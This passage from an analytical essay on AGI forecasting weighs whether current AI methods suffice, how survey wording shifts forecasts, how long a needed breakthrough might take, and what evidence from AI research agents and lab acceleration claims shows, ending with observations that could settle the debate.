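| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

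The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, focuses on automated coders, an earlier milestone than AGI. An automated coder is a system that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. The project's members have since moved their dates for this milestone both earlier and later. Such a system could still be poor at managing people or at deciding which experiments are worth running, so the dates are not forecasts of AGI, though news reports sometimes treat them that way. Even knowing exactly when an automated coder will arrive would not show whether the same methods could produce those other abilities.

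### Why a date is not an answer

The chance of AGI by a certain year T depends on three separate judgments. If s is the probability that current methods suffice, including their refinement, then

P(AGI by T) = s × P(by T if they suffice) + (1 − s) × P(by T if they don't)

Different beliefs about s can lead to the same result. The table gives an invented example for the year 2040.

| | Ana | Ben |
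|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 80% | 20% |
| AGI by 2040 if they do | 45% | 80% |
| AGI by 2040 if they don't | 20% | 30% |
| AGI by 2040 overall | 40% | 40% |

Two people can give the same date for AGI but disagree about whether it needs a breakthrough, and a survey that asked only for a date would record them as agreeing. For example, Ana may think the field already has every idea it needs, but that limits on chips, electricity and data will delay AGI for a long time. Ben may think AGI probably needs a breakthrough, but that if it doesn't, the remaining work will go quickly.

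If someone proved that current methods suffice, Ana and Ben would no longer agree. Ana would raise her estimate only to 45%, while Ben would raise his to 80%. The proof would affect Ben's plans much more than Ana's, even though it would confirm what Ana already believed.

People can also agree on s, the probability that scaling is enough, and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the odds at about even between scaling being enough and one or two more breakthroughs being necessary. This is a rare direct estimate of s, though "scaling" is as ambiguous here as in AAAI's survey. Someone who accepts his estimate, and gives AGI by 2040 a 90% chance if scaling is enough and a 50% chance if it isn't, would put the overall chance at 70%. Someone who accepts it but gives 30% and 10% would put the overall chance at 20%.

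A date can set an upper limit on s only when combined with a belief about how fast execution would be. The second term of the formula can't be negative, so s can't exceed P(AGI by T) divided by P(by T if current methods suffice). Suppose a panellist accepts the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 in the table above. If she thinks the chance would be 80% if current methods suffice, she can't consistently put s above 25%. If she thinks it would be only 25%, s could be as high as 80%. The panel's late dates are therefore compatible with strong doubts about current methods, and also with confidence in those methods but an expectation that development will be slow.

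Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the panel's fourth wave, reports that panellists whose forecasts pointed in the same direction often disagreed deeply about the reasons. For example, some attributed high company valuations and data centre construction to a bubble, while others expected better AI agents to raise revenue without more staff.

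Sarma and colleagues divide forecasters into three archetypes, based on their positions in three disputes:

- whether scaling and current architectures can produce the necessary abilities
- how fast those abilities will grow
- how fast the economy and society will change as a result

Only the first concerns s. The second affects every forecast of AGI, and the third affects those that require people to have adopted the technology. A forecaster's date could change for any of these reasons.

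### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. The estimate for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for machines that outperform people at every task. The two dates should be close together, because machines that could do every task better than people could also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation also requiring economic deployment, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether employers would adopt it.

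More likely, many respondents had no settled estimate and reacted to the question's wording. They may picture a very capable machine when they read "every task", but surgeons, priests and plumbers when they read "every occupation". The date for full automation had also been 2164 only a year earlier, and researchers seem unlikely to have learned enough in that year to justify changing a firmly held estimate by 48 years.

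Smaller changes to a survey question also affect the answers. A survey can ask for the year by which there is a 50% chance of AGI, or for the chance of AGI within the next 20 years. Consistent beliefs would produce matching answers, but people's answers tend to imply later dates when they are asked the second way. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift the result by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the 13-year shift between AI Impacts' two surveys, although framing doesn't explain that shift because both surveys used the same questions. When two different organisations' surveys differ by ten years, however, the gap may have little to do with their respondents' beliefs.

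Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, raised a related objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 researchers, including him, to take its survey. Dietterich argued that asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction encourages people to take the idea seriously. A similar objection applies to the AAAI survey, for which he served on the panel. Asking whether "scaling up current AI approaches" will succeed suggests a choice between pure scaling and something else, which obscures the option of refining current approaches.

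Organisations can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise both its first report on the panel and *Introducing LEAP* after the blogger titotal explained a mistake. The institute had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, but had presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. These can be very different. A panellist who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% for the rapid scenario, even though she gives it almost no chance of happening.

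### Forecasts that have already been tested

Some of the panel's forecasts can now be checked, at least in part, and they have mostly been too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

But the miss was smaller than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant about two. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added just two to the problems that models could already solve.

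But other evidence also suggests that forecasters underestimate AI progress. In a paper from September 2025, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, including the mathematics test MATH and the broad exam MMLU. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and less than three weeks later METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

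The experts were still more cautious about the longer term. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2028. Starting from 1.5 hours, the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027 even at METR's original seven-month doubling time. So the experts must have either expected a marked slowdown or not extended the trend.

Their dates for AGI may also be too late, but concluding this means assuming that progress on these tests brings AGI closer at a steady rate. People who think a basic ability is missing reject that assumption.

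Forecasts about the wider world have often erred in the other direction, by predicting too much progress. Brooks gives the example of social scientists who expected self-driving trucks to replace truck drivers, and so studied how to help the drivers find new work. The trucks didn't arrive on the predicted schedule. *AI 2027* also expected too much, if Naam's estimate for real research tasks is roughly correct. Both kinds of error would make sense if AI improves faster on well-defined tests than at ordinary work.

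Sarma and colleagues find the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. This would be a strong argument if the methods were independent, but Metaculus users read the surveys, survey respondents read about the models, and everyone involved has seen the same chatbots. If they all overestimated how much progress those chatbots showed, all three methods would give earlier dates.

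None of the tested forecasts addressed whether current methods suffice. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts of AGI with which to judge forecasters, and the problem is worse for s than for dates. If AGI arrives in 2032, every forecast of the date can be scored, but people may still disagree about whether its developers used a new method. Most respondents to AAAI's questions about hype wanted a public record of predictions, regularly checked for accuracy. For s, such a record would need to define "new method" in advance.

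### Who benefits from each answer

Leaders of AI laboratories have an interest in saying that current methods will reach AGI soon. Fortune notes that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and power. It also quotes Altman saying that systems that "start to point to AGI" are coming into view, and Amodei saying that AGI could come as early as 2026. Such statements are also hard to score. If 2026 ends without AGI, Amodei's prediction won't have been wrong, because he said only that AGI could come that early.

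Investment gives some independent evidence, because people risking their own money have reason to be careful. Sarma and colleagues count it as an informed bet for this reason. But investors are mostly betting that AI will earn money. A data centre that runs useful programming agents could be profitable even if AGI took another breakthrough and 40 years.

Founders of rival companies, such as LeCun and Sutskever, have the opposite interest. They need investors to believe that larger versions of today's systems aren't enough, or investors would have little reason to fund a smaller company with a different plan. But this interest doesn't fully explain LeCun's view. While he was still Meta's chief AI scientist and the company was spending heavily on LLMs, he told reporters that scaling them up wouldn't produce human-level AI.

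Academics have less money at stake, but they aren't neutral either. Few universities can afford to train a leading model, so an academic's best chance of making an important contribution is to find an idea the large laboratories have missed. Researchers who have spent decades on logic or robotics also have reason to hope that AGI needs their work. Of those who answered Brooks's questions, 74% said hype was driving the direction of AI research. That may be accurate, or it may reflect resentment of a fashion that had passed them by, or both.

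These interests are a reason to discount confident statements that suit the speaker and to pay more attention to those that don't. Altman's admission that LLMs seem much worse than people at very long tasks requiring judgment, for example, didn't help OpenAI's case. It is harder to tell whether Hassabis's even odds suit him. Google has spent enormous sums on scaling, which gives him a reason to sound more confident, but DeepMind's reputation is based on research, so it would also benefit if AGI needed one or two more breakthroughs.

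## If a breakthrough is needed, how long might it take?

People who think AGI needs a breakthrough often conclude that it must be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how soon researchers might find a replacement.

### A rule for waiting times

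Alexander relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last when its age is the only thing known about it. If a years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another r years is

P(wait > r) = a / (a + r)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment between two breakthroughs, so the fraction of the interval that has already passed, f, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If a years have passed since the last breakthrough, the whole interval lasts a/f years. The remaining wait exceeds r years exactly when f is less than a/(a + r), which has probability a/(a + r).

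This chance is one half when r = a, so the median wait equals the time already passed. It is three quarters when r = a/3, so there is a 25% chance that the breakthrough comes within a third of that time.

Alexander applies the rule to two milestones because critics of language models disagree about how much needs to change. He dates the transformer to 2017, nine years before he wrote, and modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years before.

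| Breakthrough arrives within | As large as the transformer (a = 9) | As large as deep learning (a = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 20 years | 69% | 56% |
| 50 years | 85% | 76% |

People who trust language models expect AGI in about three to five years. On this rule, someone who is sure that AGI needs a breakthrough should still give that breakthrough roughly a 25% chance of arriving in that time. But the rule also leaves a 15% chance that nothing as large as the transformer arrives for 50 years. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that the average wait under this rule is infinite, because very long waits remain too likely.

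### How far to trust it

The result depends heavily on which milestone is the right comparison. A commenter asked what had happened in 2010, and AlexNet's success in 2012 is arguably a better date for deep learning, but using it shortens the median wait by only two years. The size of the missing idea matters far more. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes reasoning, in 2024. For an idea of that size, the median wait is two years, with a 25% chance of eight months or less. For one as large as neural networks, which date from the 1950s, the median is about 70 years. Someone who thinks AGI needs only a new training method for continual learning should therefore expect a much shorter wait than someone who thinks it needs a replacement for neural networks.

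The next idea as important as the transformer may also not be the one AGI needs. An architecture that made language models ten times cheaper could be that important and still leave them unable to learn on the job. If the next such idea had a 50% chance of being the one AGI needs, the chance of having the needed idea within three years would fall from 25% to about 12.5%.

Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected to the rule itself. One called it a statistical argument from a single data point. Another noted that in 2018, a year after the transformer, the rule would have predicted a successor within about a year. It would have given only an 11% chance to what happened, which is that the transformer was still standard eight years later. A defender replied that the rule is supposed to be right on average, over many moments. But people tend to ask about the next breakthrough when AI is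 in the news, rather than at random moments. That is often soon after the last breakthrough, when the rule gives waits that are too short.

Another commenter suggested a Poisson process, in which breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate however long ago the last one was. If the average interval is m years, the chance of a breakthrough within r years is 1 − e^(−r/m). Alexander's list has 43 years between multilayer networks and deep learning, and seven between deep learning and the transformer. Averaging the two gives m = 25 and an 11% chance within three years. Using only the more recent interval gives 35%. Alexander's 25% is between these figures, so it is a reasonable guess, but two intervals are too little data to tell which figure is most accurate.

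Alexander expects the next breakthrough to come sooner than the rule implies, because AI has gained researchers faster than almost any field before it. However, new ideas may also be getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Alexander's argument from the number of researchers is also weakened because most of the new ones work on language models, and he says that the large laboratories won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling still works. Smaller laboratories have more reason to try unusual ideas, since they can't compete on scale.

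Turning a discovery into a working system also takes time. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into building larger computers, and that because these now exist, a laboratory that found a better design in 2030 could quickly train a huge version of it. This is plausible for a design that suits today's chips and data, as the transformer suited graphics processors. A design that needed different chips, or years of recorded experience from real jobs, would take longer. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the procedure that makes it practical to train networks with many layers, in 1986, and its great success in image recognition came 26 years later with AlexNet.

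The necessary idea could also exist already. Laboratories have many untested proposals, and Alexander predicts that if scaling stops working, they will spend a few months trying these until one succeeds. This assumes that one of the proposals is right and that everyone will notice the problem. If language models kept improving on tests but still couldn't learn a job over six months, scaling would appear to be working, and the laboratories might feel little pressure to try other approaches.

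### Could AI find the missing idea?

Altman bet that a better architecture was still to be found, and suggested using AI to help find it. If he is right, the history of human research may be a poor guide to how long that will take.

The opposite view is that a system without the right architecture can't invent it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten explains this in terms of hyperpolation, which means moving in a direction that the known cases don't contain, as when someone who has seen only points on a line imagines a plane. Interpolation, by contrast, fills the gaps between known cases, and extrapolation continues their pattern. The commenter argues that new paradigms require hyperpolation, that language models are systematically bad at it, and that scaling won't help. Another commenter replied that people find it hard too, so difficulty alone doesn't show that language models can't do it.

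Inventors can create abilities they don't have themselves, as people did when they invented aircraft. Similarly, a model with frozen weights could propose a learning rule for another model and test it without using that rule itself. It would have more trouble with the rest of the research project, because finding a new paradigm may take months of failed experiments, and a model that can't learn from experience would have to rely on notes about them.

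### What happened when agents tried research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

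The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. One paper, however, earned 3 out of 4 for originality, and the research directions the agents first proposed closely resembled those of the human authors. The agents went wrong later, when they dismissed their own hypotheses on the basis of small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours, both had given up their most ambitious aims. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

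Current models did better at proposing a promising direction than at judging whether a result was good enough or starting again when it wasn't, so proposing a direction may not be the hardest part for them. A system like this could think of the missing idea but discard it after testing it on a toy problem.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the results don't seem to be limited to one system. But laboratories have since released stronger models, and more training might fix faults like poor use of a budget.

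### The laboratories' own measures

AI companies report much more success. Anthropic said in August that its systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI said in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. A paper by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others cites both claims, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

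These figures measure how much of the existing work AI does, and much of that work is routine. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) notes that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person only a few hours. Clark co-founded Anthropic and is also a co-author of the paper with Hinton. A laboratory could automate most of these tasks and still depend on people to decide which experiments are worth running. The 26% figure is also not an independent measurement, because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work its models were leading.

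For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

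Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

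Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considers this estimate very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were right, the company as a whole would speed up much less. Suppose half the time for an advance goes into engineering, which AI makes 12 times faster, and half into judgments that AI doesn't speed up. The advance then takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 54%, of the original time, so research goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

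If the search for a new paradigm also went 1.9 times as fast, Alexander's median wait of nine years would shrink to less than five. But nobody has measured AI's effect on that kind of search. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Kirgis found much the same division of labour in academic research.

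Anthropic's newest statement goes further, but only as a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which the company says it has met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

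### Would the acceleration feed itself?

If better AI speeds up research enough, each advance could bring the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this process would sustain itself, with the number of researchers and the amount of compute held constant. The condition is

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Each e is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The first, e₁, is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvements, and it is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. The second, e₂, is how much that rate rises as AI becomes more capable, and e₃ is how much AI capability rises as algorithms improve. If the total is below 1, the acceleration fades unless people keep adding researchers or compute.

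They estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham estimates about 1.7 times. Two serious estimates differ so widely that neither multiple deserves much trust, but both put the feedback below the threshold for now. Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's later findings count against that, at least for one company on tasks that are easy to check.

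Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce the missing idea. Cunningham's team distinguishes narrow abilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad abilities that matter for most work. AI could become extremely good at making transformers cheaper to train without finding out how to make them learn on the job. Adding more agents may not help much either, because a thousand copies of one model may well keep trying the same few ideas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as developers put more agents on a problem, more of the work becomes repetition.

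On the other hand, one good idea is enough for a breakthrough, and a modest increase in the number of experiments could bring it forward even without a self-sustaining acceleration.

### The evidence from mathematics

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence that AI can produce original ideas. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel, who says a model went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He is apparently referring to OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believes he has proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, with help from Claude.

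Alpöge's proof was unverified at the time of the report, and a person worked on it with the model. To qualify for a Millennium prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, a solution must be published and then win general acceptance over at least two years, so no claim from 2026 can qualify before 2028. A computer can check a proof sooner if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

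If either result holds up, it will be hard to argue that language models only recombine what they have read. Patel thinks AI research will go the same way. He says it resembles the mathematics AI is best at, because it rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and researchers can check the results.

The weak point in this comparison is that ideas in AI research can be much harder to check than proofs. A program can check a formal proof in seconds or hours, so a model can try and fail thousands of times. Testing whether a new design learns a job over six months could take six months, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. AI research is most like mathematics when a short experiment gives a reliable answer, as in work on training efficiency. The abilities that critics say are missing, such as continual learning, are among the slowest to test.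 AI may therefore find many useful refinements before it finds the breakthrough those critics have in mind.

### When the idea is already known

Even if AGI needs no new idea, the remaining engineering could take decades. Self-driving cars were demonstrated convincingly long before they became a useful product. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004, and the best entrant covered about seven of roughly 140 miles. In 2005, five vehicles finished a course of similar length. In 2007, six completed a mock city course, obeying traffic rules and driving among other cars.

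Google hired several of the leading competitors and began its own project in 2009. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use the technology within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in October 2020, 15 years after the successful desert race, and only in part of the Phoenix area. The service now covers several American cities, but most of the world still has no comparable service.

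Much of the delay in self-driving came from rare events. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, describes it as a "march of nines", in which each step, from 90% reliability to 99%, then to 99.9%, and so on, takes about the same effort. If every step took two years, a system that worked 90% of the time would need eight more years to reach 99.999%.

Self-driving took more than execution, because the cars of 2005 lacked modern deep learning, which later transformed how they recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. Still, eight years passed between AlexNet and Waymo's public service. The delay may be shorter for AGI, since spreadsheet mistakes are rarely fatal and companies can use an unreliable system while people check its work. But AGI in the demanding sense has to do that work without constant checking, across thousands of occupations.

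Nuclear fusion has taken much longer. The hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people could release energy by fusing atoms, and a few years later the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot, dense and well confined a fuel must be to produce more energy than it consumes. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from a pellet of fuel after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity, and ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, isn't scheduled to run on its full fuel mixture until 2039.

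From the late 1960s to the late 1990s, fusion researchers improved the product of density, temperature and confinement time by a factor of thousands. Clear, measurable progress therefore doesn't set AI apart from fusion, contrary to what one commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests. Fusion progress later slowed, partly because the next step needed a much larger and more expensive machine, which resembles Ord's worry about the cost of scaling reinforcement learning. An important difference is that investors now spend far more on AI each year than governments ever spent on fusion.

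So whether AGI needs a breakthrough doesn't determine how soon it will arrive. Suppose it needs an idea as large as the transformer, followed by five years of engineering. Under Alexander's rule, the idea has a 36% chance of coming within five years, so AGI has a 36% chance of arriving within ten. Someone who thinks every necessary idea is already known, but expects the engineering to take as long as it did for self-driving cars, should put the chance of AGI within ten years below 36%.

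## Which observations would settle the question?

An announcement of AGI would settle little unless both sides had agreed beforehand on what "AGI" and "breakthrough" meant. Suppose a laboratory announces in 2031 that it has built AGI from a language model that retrains part of itself every night. People who think only execution remains could call the nightly training a refinement of methods from the 2020s. Their critics could call it the missing breakthrough, and some might deny that the system was AGI.

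### Why the claim is hard to test

Almost any invention can be called "execution", as the dispute over reasoning models showed, and either side can also change the definition of AGI. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes the programmer Victor Taelin's forecast of AGI by the end of 2025. He meant an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. David Patterson, another forecaster in the collection, defines AGI as AI capable of doing all jobs. A supporter of execution could declare victory once AI met Taelin's standard, while a critic waited for it to meet Patterson's. *2025 in AI predictions* describes "AGI" as less and less useful as a term and recommends concrete criteria.

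People can disagree about whether even a numerical prediction came true. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* scores this as false "in the relevant sense", arguing that lines of code are a poor measure. Someone who counted lines might have scored it differently.

Secrecy also makes the question harder to settle, because nobody outside a laboratory can classify a method that the laboratory hasn't described. On the prediction site Manifold, users can bet on whether the transformer was the last breakthrough AGI needed. The market's creator plans to resolve it using published research, documented developments at the laboratories and statements by leading researchers. Many of those researchers will work for the companies involved, which may want to present their success as the result of either good planning or a brilliant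 discovery.

The two answers also need different kinds of evidence. A laboratory could prove that known methods suffice by building AGI with them. No single failed experiment could prove that they don't, because a larger model or better data might still succeed. Repeated failures could strengthen the case that a new idea is needed, but they wouldn't prove it. Building AGI with a new method wouldn't prove that the method was necessary either, unless someone also showed that older methods couldn't achieve the same result.

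### Drawing the lines in advance

The remedy is to set the definitions before anyone knows the outcome. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* does this for architecture. Under its rules, a model is a transformer if attention layers move most of the information between tokens, and linear attention counts as attention. Qwen3.5 is therefore a transformer, since it uses only linear and ordinary attention. Jamba probably isn't, because it has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer.

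The line is somewhat arbitrary, since linear attention and Mamba layers are mathematically similar, but drawing it now is more useful than drawing a better one after the result is known. In February 2026, traders gave a 44% chance that the first AGI would be a transformer.

That market leaves out training methods, and many critics think the missing idea is a training method. Covering those would take a dated list of what counts as known. A list for 2026 might contain:

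- transformers and their hybrids with linear attention or state-space layers
- pre-training by next-token prediction, on text and other media
- reinforcement learning on the outcomes of a model's own attempts
- notes, search, tools and other software around the model
- periodic retraining on new data, including with small sets of added weights

Test-time training, in which a model updates its weights during use, would not be on the list. For unclear cases, a panel could classify each method when its inventors publish it, before anyone knows whether it leads to AGI.

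*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how to do something similar for abilities. For each of five fields, including logistics, game design and mathematics, it names one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. One of the easier tasks is to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. The model may use only a generic harness and may not be fine-tuned for the game. Setting these conditions in advance rules out the kind of argument that followed Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. But the author relied heavily on two AI models to judge how the predictions stood in August, and a stricter version would name independent human judges.

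### RAND's $10 billion test

Sarma and colleagues call the dispute over current methods "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting" and divide it into two questions: whether scaling will continue to produce gains, and whether those gains, however long they continue, lead to general intelligence.

People who answer yes to both hold what the RAND report calls the "continuation and sufficiency" position. It allows for tools, retrieval, chain-of-thought reasoning and incremental changes to the architecture, so it is close to the execution view and broader than a belief in scaling alone. The opposing position, "plateau and insufficiency", includes people with very different views. Some call for a few specific innovations, such as LeCun's JEPA. Others doubt that producing fluent language involves understanding at all, a view Emily Bender and her co-authors summed up as "stochastic parrots".

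Sarma's team expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They would look at whether the resulting models can handle unfamiliar problems, infer causes, and complete long, multi-step tasks. They don't propose using prediction error or familiar benchmarks, because both sides expect those to improve. Strong results would support the view that current methods suffice. If the models remained brittle despite the huge increase in compute, that would strengthen the case that something is missing.

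GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the RAND report under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised the text. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the report is a fair guide to what people on each side have published. But the proposal is one paragraph in a survey of the debate and lacks the experimental design it would need.

The design's main gap is that methods change along with spending. By the time a laboratory spends $10 billion on a run, it will also have changed its data, its reinforcement learning and perhaps its architecture. The table gives invented success rates on a set of unfamiliar problems.

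| | $1 billion run | $10 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2026 | 20% | 30% |
| Methods of 2029 | 35% | 70% |

In this example, more money alone adds 10 points, newer methods alone add 15, and combining the two adds another 25, much as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. An outsider would see only the total rise from 20% to 70%, and could credit it to scaling or to new ideas, depending on what they already believed.

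To separate these effects, someone would have to spend $10 billion on outdated methods to measure the number in the top right of the table, and no company has a commercial reason to do that. A laboratory could instead run the old methods at several smaller budgets and extrapolate the curve, as Gundlach's team did for the LSTM, though with the same risk that the curve bends. The result would still not show whether the changes between 2026 and 2029 were refinements or new methods, which is why the dated list is needed.

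The software around a model, called a harness, is another source of confusion. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects fairly simple improvements in harnesses to make models much more useful, especially on very large tasks. If the $10 billion model also had a better harness, some of its success on long tasks would come from the harness rather than the training run. Testing the older and newer models with the same harness would help, if it suited both.

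The threshold should be an amount of compute rather than a price. If a dollar keeps buying 1.5 times as much computing power each year, $10 billion will buy about 3.4 times as much in 2029 as in 2026. Laboratories also rarely publish the cost of a run, so outsiders might not know that a run had crossed a price threshold.

Sarma and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out how to design tests that distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation. Without such tests, each side could dispute what the expensive models had shown. The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores and the test's contamination suggest how quickly a test can stop measuring performance on unfamiliar problems.

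### Six observations worth looking for

The observations below would be more informative than the cost of a training run. The dates are rough estimates and assume someone decides to make each measurement.

| Observation | What it would show | Who could measure it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods improve greatly when rerun with far more compute | Scale alone matters more than critics think | A large laboratory, or a government that pays for the compute | Now at small scale; perhaps never at full scale |
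| A system learns a job over six months using only listed methods | Continual learning doesn't need a new method | An employer working with independent evaluators | 2027 at the earliest |
| Scores stay flat on fresh private tests while compute keeps growing | Known methods may be near their limit | Independent testers such as METR and ARC Prize | After about three years of flat scores |
| A rival architecture wins at equal compute, by a lead that grows with scale | A better framework than the transformer exists | Universities at small scale, laboratories at large scale | Any time |
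| A new method provides an ability that old methods lack even with 100 times the compute | The ability probably depends on a new idea | The laboratory that has both systems | Within a year or two of the discovery |
| An audit finds which ideas the first AGI needed | Whether AGI took a breakthrough | Auditors with access to the developer's code and records | After AGI |

The job test addresses the ability that critics mention most. It would have to separate what the system learned on the job from what its developer taught it. An employer could give the system the same access as a new employee and, after six months, compare it with a copy that lacked the notes and weight changes it had accumulated. Both would receive new tasks that required knowledge of the company. If the experienced system did much better, and its lead was similar to the improvement of human recruits over the same period,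 it would have learned the job. The developer would also have to disclose its methods to the evaluators, who could keep them secret from competitors.

Success in one job wouldn't prove that known methods suffice for AGI, because that job might be unusually easy to describe in notes. Success in ten very different jobs would be far more persuasive. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a larger context window or better training might fix it a year later.

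Patel has given a smaller, more specific version. *2025 in AI predictions* records his median date of 2028 for an AI system that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The system would have to find receipts on different websites, chase people for missing invoices by email, and file the form. A week is too short to test how well a system learns over months, but the task is messy, has a clear end, and isn't something a laboratory would design to make its model look good.

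A plateau would have to be interpreted at least as carefully. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, three years of flat scores would mean that a 64-fold increase had produced no visible improvement. That would cast doubt on the execution view, especially if developers had also refined their methods during those years. But scores also flatten when a test contains faulty questions, or when developers stop working on the skill it measures.

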